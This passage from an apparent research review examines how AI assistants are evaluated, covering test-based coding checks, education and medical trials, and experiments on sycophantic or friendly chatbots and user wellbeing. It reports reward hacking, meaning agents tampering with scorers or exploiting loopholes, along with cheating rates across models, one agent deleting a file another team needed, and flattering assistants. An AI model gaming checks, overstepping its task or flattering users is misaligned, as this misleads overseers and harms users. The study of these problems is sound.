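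The tests were too narrow to catch several kinds of fault. Some of the changes that maintainers rejected were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the program or did not solve the problem at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more test-passing changes that didn't work. Claude 4 Opus passed more often still, but maintainers approved hardly any more of its changes, because many that now passed were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

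METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. All five models are now more than a year old. The study is still relevant to reward design because a developer who trains on tests alone gives the same reward to a clean repair as to one that breaks something the tests don't cover.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often wrote the tests in such benchmarks to confirm one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail. METR checked for this by asking maintainers to review 31 failed changes across 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one of the problems. In this benchmark, which people had already screened for unfair tests, failing is strong evidence that a change is bad, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is good.

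### From code to software that people use

Even code that deserves acceptance may not lead to anything people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did afterwards. They estimated the combined effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

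| Output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any of the four.

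Their explanation is that people still have to review code and prepare releases. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In a simplified version with equal weights, a stage's output is

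output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code arriving, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26.

Here the completed task was a commit, but the goal was a release. An assistant trained to increase the number of commits would get better at writing code, which is no longer the bottleneck. One trained to write code that people can review quickly might produce fewer commits but more releases.

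The comparison isn't randomized, and programmers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools that don't use AI, and by checking that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand. They can't measure quality directly, so each release might contain more improvements than before. Their data also leave out software that companies write for internal use. People may need more time to discover new apps, in which case use will rise later.

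### Practice scores and exams

The difference between a task and its goal is especially clear in education, where students solve practice problems to learn, not because anyone needs the answers. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam on the same material without AI.

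| Practiced with | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Both assistants were very successful as measured by completed problems, but the ordinary chatbot left students worse prepared for the exam. The other more than doubled their practice scores but made no clear difference to their exam scores. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the problem either. Carrell and West's study of the Air Force Academy similarly found that professors who raised scores in the introductory course left students less prepared for the next one.

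This doesn't mean that AI tutors hinder learning in general. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for about eight weeks. Teachers planned each lesson, students worked with the tutor in pairs, and the class then discussed their work. Another organization, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the final test, which matters because Google was evaluating its own product.

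Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.488. That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The benefit was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation higher a student had started. On that estimate, a student who began one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, compared with about 0.45 for a student who began one standard deviation above.

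Google and Fab AI also report that each extra hour of use raised scores by 0.016. This is close to the overall gain of 0.258 divided by the average classroom use of about 15 hours, which gives 0.017, so it isn't separate evidence that longer use helps. The calculation spreads the benefit evenly over the hours and can't show whether the fifteenth hour helped as much as the first. Google and Fab AI nonetheless call the unexpectedly heavy use as promising as the test results, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a measure of engagement.

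In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, those with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence. Students with access also took part less in the course's online system, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

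The trials differ in too many ways to contradict each other directly. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around the tutor, while the American students could use it alongside their other coursework and may have used it in place of that work. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that another study by one of the university researchers found possible benefits for struggling middle school students who did a little AI-supported practice.

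The outcomes also differ. An outside organization's test measures fairly directly what students know. A final grade depends on the instructor and may include credit for taking part, so grades could fall along with participation even if students learned just as much. If that explains part of the result, the loss of learning was smaller than 0.37. Neither trial measured what students still knew a year later, or whether they could use it.

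### Correct diagnoses that patients didn't receive

AI medical assistants often do well on tests that don't involve patients. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do about it, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home.

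| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. Some left out important symptoms. In other cases the model mentioned the right condition among several, and the participant didn't pick it out.

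The models had medical knowledge, but the check was too narrow to show whether patients would benefit from it. An assistant trained only to answer complete case descriptions gets no reward for asking about missing symptoms or for making the one important possibility stand out. Simulating the patient with another language model didn't solve this, since results with simulated patients didn't predict the difficulties that real patients had. This is a reason for caution about the many training experiments that rely on simulated users.

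Participants were acting out a situation, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully. The three models date from 2024, and current ones may be much better at getting the facts from users. Medical exam scores can't establish how much better, because the 2024 models already scored high.

### How a narrow check becomes a target

The models in these studies were mostly not trying to exploit the check, or at least nobody looked for that. Training adds the problem of reward hacking, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". For example, an agent might tamper with the program that scores its work instead of doing the work.

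Cheating can spread during reinforcement learning because it passes the check more often than honest work does. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 100 times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It works honestly in 95 attempts and passes in 10 of them. In the other five it happens on a way of cheating, and all five pass. Training commonly compares each attempt's score with the average, which here is 0.15. Cheating scores 0.85 above that average, while honest work scores about 0.045 below it on average. Training therefore makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely.

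On an easy task, where honest attempts pass 95 percent of the time, cheating scores only about 0.05 above average, so the incentive to cheat is about 18 times weaker than on a hard task. Developers rely on automatic checks to teach models difficult work, where a faulty check does the most damage.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. In one test, agents do ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios where a shortcut is available. The tracker reports cheating in 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free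 up space on a shared system and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

These figures measure behavior in tests and can't show which part of a model's training produced it. The intervals are also wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate is 4.1 percent), so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is clear. Some of the most capable models cheat least, which suggests that developers can train on automatic checks without producing an agent that habitually games them.

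A low rate of cheating may also depend on the circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work.

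Cheating makes completion rates hard to compare. If one model passes 50 percent of tasks honestly and another 20 percent by cheating, the check wrongly ranks it above a model that passes 60 percent honestly. Cheating is also hard to find, and Efroni notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can miss it. Efroni therefore plants loopholes whose use a program can detect automatically. This gives a reliable count of how often the planted loopholes are used, but it can't count the use of any others.

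### The case for completion measures

A completion check is usually more reliable than a rating, because a well-written test gives the same program the same result every time. In one small study, by contrast, people choosing between the same responses three days later repeated only 68 percent of their choices. A completion check also does not reward the warm tone or false assurance that raters tend to like, because a program that crashes will fail however confidently the assistant describes it.

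Faults in completion measures are also easier to repair than faults in measures of user preference. When maintainers reject a change that passed its tests, they can explain why, and someone can write a test for that fault. A developer who learns that users prefer agreeable answers has no such simple fix, because the preference belongs to the users. Completion measures can also test the goal more directly. The final test in Sierra Leone and the exam in Turkey were both completion measures, but they checked what students could do rather than whether the practice problems had answers.

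The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses human judgment of finished work. It contains 240 freelance projects, in fields such as design, animation and architecture, that clients had paid professionals to complete. AI agents receive the same instructions and files. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. Because the evaluators judge the whole product, they can catch faults that nobody thought to write a test for.

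When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models that first scored near zero were already passing many automatic tests, which suggests that the index measured something those tests left out. The rapid rise since then suggests that models have improved at that too.

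Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed with each other about 94 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3 percent of projects would agree as often, because they would both reject nearly everything. The best agent now succeeds on about four projects in ten. Random decisions at that rate would match only about half the time, so measuring agreement again would be much more informative.

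Human judgment also reintroduces some of the weaknesses of ratings. An evaluator can see that an animation is jerky, but may not notice that a building plan breaks a local rule, and does not learn whether the client's business improved. Human evaluation is also expensive, especially for the very large number of attempts in training, and a reward model trained to imitate the evaluators would add its own errors.

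## Randomised experiments: what users rate highly and what happens to them

Researchers who recruit an assistant's users can later ask them how things went, unlike evaluators of finished work. Researchers can also randomly assign users to versions of the assistant, so that the results don't depend on which people chose which version. Most of these experiments concern personal advice, companionship and mood, where no program can check a reply.

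### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, in an eight-turn chat with GPT-4o. The assistant took the side of half of them and disapproved of what the other half had done. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points higher or lower the answers were after agreeing replies than after disapproving ones.

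| Question | Real conflict, live chat | Imagined conflict, one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | +2.07 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −0.49 | −1.34 |

In the live chat, people rated agreeing replies 9 percent higher in quality and were 10 percent less willing to make amends after reading them. Trust in the assistant was also 8 to 9 percent higher. When people wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict, 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an agreeing one.

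A developer who trained on the quality ratings would therefore have made the assistant more agreeable and its users less inclined to apologize. Whether that would have harmed them is less clear. Reddit users had judged the person in each imagined conflict to be in the wrong, so by that standard the agreement was unwarranted. Nobody made such a judgment about the real conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues had asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants probably had nothing to apologize for. The researchers also measured intentions within minutes of the chat and did not find out whether anyone made up with a friend.

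The experiment also compared two extremes. According to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one assistant was told to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. There was no neutral assistant, because people often took neutral replies as mild agreement, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from undeserved criticism.

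In a third experiment, with 801 people, quality ratings also depended on who people thought had written the reply. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written it and told others that the same text came from an AI. People rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher, which is over two thirds of the 0.90-point effect of a reply agreeing with them. Agreement changed people's view of the conflict about equally under both labels, so knowing that a reply came from an AI did not protect them from its influence.

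### How much agreement people reward

If users simply preferred more agreement, they would always rate the most flattering assistant highest. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. In a benchmark test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three political proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it out of five.

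| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Respect, relative to the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, relative to the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the accuracy-first version clearly lower on respect and satisfaction, but their ratings of the other three versions did not differ significantly. The version with extra flattery was not rated significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on three other tests. With only about 50 people per version, the estimates are uncertain by roughly a quarter of a point, so the extra flattery could have had a small effect.

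Participants rated a version that kept 60 percent of its answers correct under pressure almost the same as one that kept 9 percent. They were discussing opinions, so they had little chance to catch the errors that the benchmark exposed, and their ratings don't show that they knowingly accepted false answers. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed with people. People may have disliked the way the accuracy-first version disagreed with them, which a developer could fix without making it less accurate.

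A separate group of 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. An AI grader scored the final drafts almost identically for all four, within about 0.04 points on a five-point scale. People who used the accuracy-first version added more words, but their emails weren't detectably better. In this easy task, a more agreeable assistant apparently didn't lead to worse emails. Different people gave the ratings and wrote the emails, so the study can't show whether those who liked their assistant more also wrote better emails.

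Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that heavy flattery can reduce approval. They wrote replies to conflicts at work and in private life at five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. About a thousand people rated them. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then fell for the two sycophantic levels. Perceived warmth also usually peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for hyper-sycophantic replies.

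These experiments disagree partly because they made different comparisons. The disapproving assistant in the live chats resembles a critical reply on the five-level scale, and the agreeing one was only about as agreeable as leading commercial models. Cheng and colleagues may therefore have compared the low end of a curve with a point near its peak, while Yu and Rau also measured beyond the peak. Naveed and Fain found a low end followed by a plateau.

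Yu and Rau also asked different questions. Their participants judged each reply against six statements about flattery, including "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." Those statements could have made people suspicious of replies they would otherwise have enjoyed. Participants were also reading about other people's conflicts, and flattery may be easier to notice when someone else receives it. That can't fully explain the difference, because the participants Cheng and colleagues placed in imagined conflicts preferred agreement.

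If users give their highest ratings to moderate agreement, training on those ratings probably won't produce the most extreme flattery. It would still make an assistant less likely to criticise, even when the user needs criticism.

### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Single conversations can't show how ratings or wellbeing change with regular use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and taking a personal interest in the user. They gave each participant a model with one of five levels of this behavior, from very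 cold to very friendly. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics.

After every conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. Before and after the month, they filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

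| Comparison | Engaging | Likeable | Helpful | Emotional health after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly models, relative to cold ones | +7.4 | +5.4 | +0.2 (no clear difference) | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Emotional topics, relative to politics | +0.6 (no clear difference) | +2.1 | −4.3 | −0.06 standard deviations |

Here, "helpful" ratings matched changes in users' emotional health better than "likeable" ratings did. People liked the friendly models more but did not rate them more helpful, and their emotional health was no better. A developer would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about friendliness from the "likeable" ratings but not from the "helpful" ones. When talking about emotional topics, people liked the models slightly more but found them less helpful, and their emotional health was slightly worse. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations affected neither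 the ratings nor emotional health. With only three comparisons, the match could be a coincidence.

The friendly models improved people's mood, but the benefit faded. Participants reported their mood before and after each conversation. On average over the month, those with friendly models felt about 2.5 points better afterwards than those with cold ones. However, mood after talking to friendly models fell by 0.12 points per session, compared with 0.04 for cold ones, so the difference shrank by about 1.5 points over the twenty sessions.

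Friendly models' lead in engagement ratings also shrank, from 11 points at the start to 4 at the end, partly because people grew to like the cold models more. A company that relied on ratings from first conversations would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with friendly models were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Their sense that the model understood them declined over the month. Users may therefore want to return to an assistant they enjoy less than they used to, which is another reason to be careful about using return visits to measure benefit.

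Kirk and colleagues also classified 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, since about a quarter of people would show this combination if changes in wanting and liking were random and unrelated. The difference between groups is better evidence, and suggests one additional case for every 23 people given a friendly model rather than a cold one. But the test for this difference was one-sided, which makes statistical significance easier to reach.

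The trial found no benefit to emotional health from friendliness. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a moderate benefit is unlikely, but the trial was too small to detect much weaker effects. About 89 percent of participants completed the month, which is good for a study that asked for daily conversations.

Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the questionnaires a month later. Participants who talked about politics for a month ended with better emotional health than this group, while those who discussed emotional topics did not differ from it. This suggests that a month of emotional conversations neither helped nor harmed people. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

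### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much the assistant agreed with users instead of how friendly it was. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers gave all three versions the same instructions on tone and did not tell participants which one they had.

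People consistently rated conversations with the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than those with the neutral one. They also felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. But people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 56 percent of the time.

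Most other outcomes did not differ between the groups. Participants spent as much time with other people and felt as well understood by them as those who had the neutral assistant did. They were also as willing to admit they might be wrong, and their general mood was no different. The researchers had said in advance that social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so it would be wise to repeat the experiment before relying on this result. Because the comparison was with a neutral assistant, the experiment also doesn't show how satisfied participants would have been with no AI at all.

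Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user was considering or had done something unwise, because agreement is most likely to do harm there. The average effect is presumably smaller in ordinary use, which includes many tasks like making spreadsheets and finding recipes. About 16 percent of participants in the AI groups did not finish all twelve sessions, but dropout was similar across the three versions, so it probably explains little of the difference.

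The researchers suggest that sycophantic AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People who used the neutral assistant felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41 percent of the drop in social satisfaction. But the researchers randomised only which assistant people used, and becoming unhappy with their friends might have made people feel less understood by them.

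Another explanation is that users left the conversations thinking worse of the people they had discussed. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant did not assign more blame than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no less likely to consider the other side. Given this result, some of the effect in the experiments about quarrels may have come from the assistant that condemned people's behavior, although those experiments measured willingness to make amends rather than blame or consideration of the other side.

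### What "helpful" picks up

Friendliness did not raise helpfulness ratings in the British trial, but agreement raised them in the American one. In the experiment on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues similarly found that rewriting some replies in the warm tone of a close friend had no significant effect on quality ratings, while agreement increased them. People can apparently tell whether an assistant is being friendly or useful, but find it harder to tell whether it is useful or just agreeing with them. This reading is tentative because the models, topics and countries differed.

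Questions about specific kinds of support might measure helpfulness better than one general question. In an experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues asked about four kinds of support after a single conversation. The sycophantic assistant scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), validation (0.73) and making people feel certain (0.39). It scored no higher on practical advice and new perspectives. A general question about helpfulness combines these kinds of support, so an assistant can score well on it by reassuring people without giving them better information.

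The same pattern appears when people choose an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try short conversations with all three versions, unlabelled, and pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that recorded only the choice would miss this difference.

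These experiments show that people's choices measure something other than the quality of the advice. This doesn't mean they chose badly, since a person might reasonably want to feel understood more than to get advice.

### Advice that people followed

Another possible sign of success is that users follow the assistant's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75 percent later reported following its advice. Following it did not improve their wellbeing.

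Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the researchers asked about wellbeing straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, when they also asked whether people had followed the advice. Even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, 60 percent said they had. A company that counted followed advice as a success would judge this assistant very effective.

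Whether people follow advice is a weak measure of its value because they decide before they know how it will turn out. They do use some judgment. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But an assistant trained to get its advice followed would learn to write persuasive justifications.

The result doesn't prove that the advice was useless. Two weeks is a short time for a career decision to show benefits, and a 20-minute conversation is a small intervention. The average might also have stayed the same because some people benefited and others did worse. And people reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, which they may have exaggerated because the researchers asking had arranged the conversation.

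### Evidence of benefit

Conversations with AI can make people feel better at the time. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people talked with GPT-4 for about five minutes on each of three subjects, assigned from a set of twelve that included gratitude, guilt and depression. Another 193 people wrote about the same subjects in a journal. The chatbot group was happier afterwards than the journal group for nine of the twelve subjects, and the advantage was greatest for the most unpleasant ones.

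The chatbot matched people's emotional tone but was usually a little more positive, and when the subject was painful, people's messages gradually became more positive too. A considerate friend might do the same. Heffner and colleagues also raise the possibility that steering people towards cheerful topics distracts them from working through a problem. Happiness ratings taken right after the conversation can't distinguish between these possibilities.

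The comparison with journaling is also weaker than a randomized one. The researchers assigned topics at random, but they don't describe randomly assigning people to the chatbot or the journal. The chatbot group was almost eight years older on average and 43 percent female, compared with 62 percent for the journal group. Age and sex did not account for the result in the statistical analysis, but other differences might. Journal writers also spent only about a minute on each topic, so some of the benefit may have come from having longer to reflect. However, people's first messages to the chatbot closely resembled the journal entries in length and tone, which suggests that the two groups approached the topics in much the same way.

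The evidence for lasting benefit comes more from chatbots designed for therapy. Heffner and colleagues cite evidence that older programs with scripted replies, such as Woebot and Wysa, reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also report promising results from the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot in people with clinical-level symptoms. These programs draw on methods such as cognitive behavioral therapy, in which patients practice skills between sessions.

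These results don't contradict the British trial, in which a month of conversations left emotional health unchanged. Patients with serious symptoms have more room to improve than a cross-section of the public, and a therapy program is designed to help them improve. The difference is encouraging for reward design because it suggests that the lack of benefit in the British trial isn't inherent in talking to a machine. But the results don't show whether patients would give higher ratings to the individual replies that helped them.

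### Two weeks without an assistant

Trials that give people a chatbot show how it affects them when they start using it. Cathy Mengying Fang led an earlier four-week trial of this kind, which studied extended chatbot use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that such trials can only study new users, who are becoming harder to find. Their study instead took AI away from people who already used it.

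The experiment included 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for messages sent from participants' ChatGPT accounts on any device.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
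| Loneliness two weeks after they ended | −0.16 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 |
| Emotional state | No clear change |
| General psychological wellbeing | No clear change |
| Time spent working | No clear change |

This is probably because people asked each other for things they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT, such as recipes or ideas for work. Only 7.7 percent of the written comments mentioned this explicitly, although others described seeking out more conversation in general.

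This matters for the validity of ratings because no individual reply was at fault. An assistant may give a user an excellent recipe and deserve the thumbs-up, while she misses a phone call with her sister. Better ratings can identify bad answers. But no judgment of the recipe, however careful or well informed, could reflect that loss, because it would not show what she would have done without the assistant.

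The evidence for the effect is only suggestive. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect on loneliness might be tiny. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3. When a study has too few participants to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates of that effect tend to be too large.

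Dropout was also uneven. By the end of the experiment, 14 percent of the group asked to give up AI for two weeks had left, compared with 26 percent of the group asked to give it up for one day. The bonus may explain the gap, since it was $80 for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day. Uneven dropout could produce a false effect if the people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed. The extra dropouts make up about 13.5 percent of the people who would otherwise have remained, so to produce an effect of 0.10 standard deviations they would have needed to be roughly 0.10/0.135, or 0.74, standard deviations less lonely than the rest. That is a large difference, and the result changed little when the researchers gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts.

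Awareness of the treatment is harder to deal with. Everyone in this experiment knew whether they had given up AI, whereas people in the sycophancy experiments didn't know which assistant they had. Those who had gone without AI for two weeks might have wanted to believe that giving it up had done them good. But if that were the main cause, they would probably have reported being happier too, and they didn't.

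Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Those who wanted more money may depend on AI for work or study, and perhaps lose more by giving it up. The researchers don't recommend that people stop using AI, given its practical benefits.

### Which experiments test the rating itself

The most useful experiments for judging a reward signal collect a rating and measure a later outcome for the same people. Liang and colleagues did this with shoppers, who rated an assistant's service before and after learning whether they had bought the right product. Only two of the experiments on advice and companionship come close to this design.

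| Experiment | What people judged straight away | Later outcome in the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | How engaging, likeable and helpful the model was | Emotional and social health after a month |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | Helpfulness of each conversation | Social satisfaction over three weeks |
| Cheng and colleagues | Quality and trust | None; intentions minutes later |
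| Naveed and Fain | Respect, satisfaction and trust | None; different people did the writing task |
| Yu and Rau | Trust, competence and warmth | None |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Wellbeing and intention to follow the advice | Wellbeing and reported action two weeks later |
| Heffner and colleagues | Happiness | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | No rating of conversations | Loneliness and social life up to four weeks after the start |

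Having both from the same people makes it possible to test Prentice's criterion, which requires that people who give the same rating fare equally well whichever assistant they had. The three-week study almost settles this for one outcome. Suppose that social satisfaction depends on the helpfulness rating and on which assistant the person used:

social satisfaction = a + b × rating + c × (1 if sycophantic, 0 if neutral)

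If the sycophantic assistant raised ratings by an amount r, its total effect on satisfaction was br + c, where b is the difference in satisfaction associated with each extra rating point and c is the assistant's effect at a given rating. The researchers measured this total as −0.19. If people who give higher ratings tend to be more satisfied with their social lives, b is positive, so c must be lower than −0.19. People with the sycophantic assistant are then less satisfied than other people who gave the same rating, and the criterion fails. The criterion can hold only if c is zero, which makes b negative. A developer would then have to lower the helpfulness rating to improve people's social lives. If the drop of 0.19 was real, a developer should not raise the rating in the hope of improving social satisfaction in either case.

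The month-long trial gives less reason to doubt the "helpful" rating, because the rating and emotional health either moved in the same direction or both stayed the same. The published averages can't show whether people who gave equal ratings to friendly and cold models ended the month equally well. Comparing individual participants could show this, if the comparison accounted for how cheerful they were at the start. Ibrahim and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can already make that comparison for sycophancy.

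## Surveys and panels: time spent and wellbeing

The randomized experiments on advice and companionship followed people for about a month. Company usage logs cover every user for years, and researchers have begun to compare such logs with questionnaires about how users' lives are going. To interpret these comparisons, we need to know what an hour of use measures.

### What an hour can mean

Suppose three people each use an assistant for 45 minutes a day. An exporter has it translate letters that used to take her two hours, so she saves 75 minutes. An accountant tries to get a working spreadsheet macro, gives up, and asks a colleague, who fixes the problem in ten minutes, so he has lost the 45 minutes he spent with the assistant. The third person opens the app every evening out of habit, with no particular question. The logged time is the same for all three.

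If the assistant improved, the letters might take 20 minutes and the macro five. Both people would be better off, and their combined use would fall from 90 minutes to 25. OpenAI similarly says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But use would also fall if both people gave up on the assistant.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in a survey. If each extra hour of use goes with higher wellbeing in half of users and wellbeing that is lower by the same amount in the other half, the overall correlation can be zero even though time spent affects everyone.

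### Does heavier use go with lower wellbeing?

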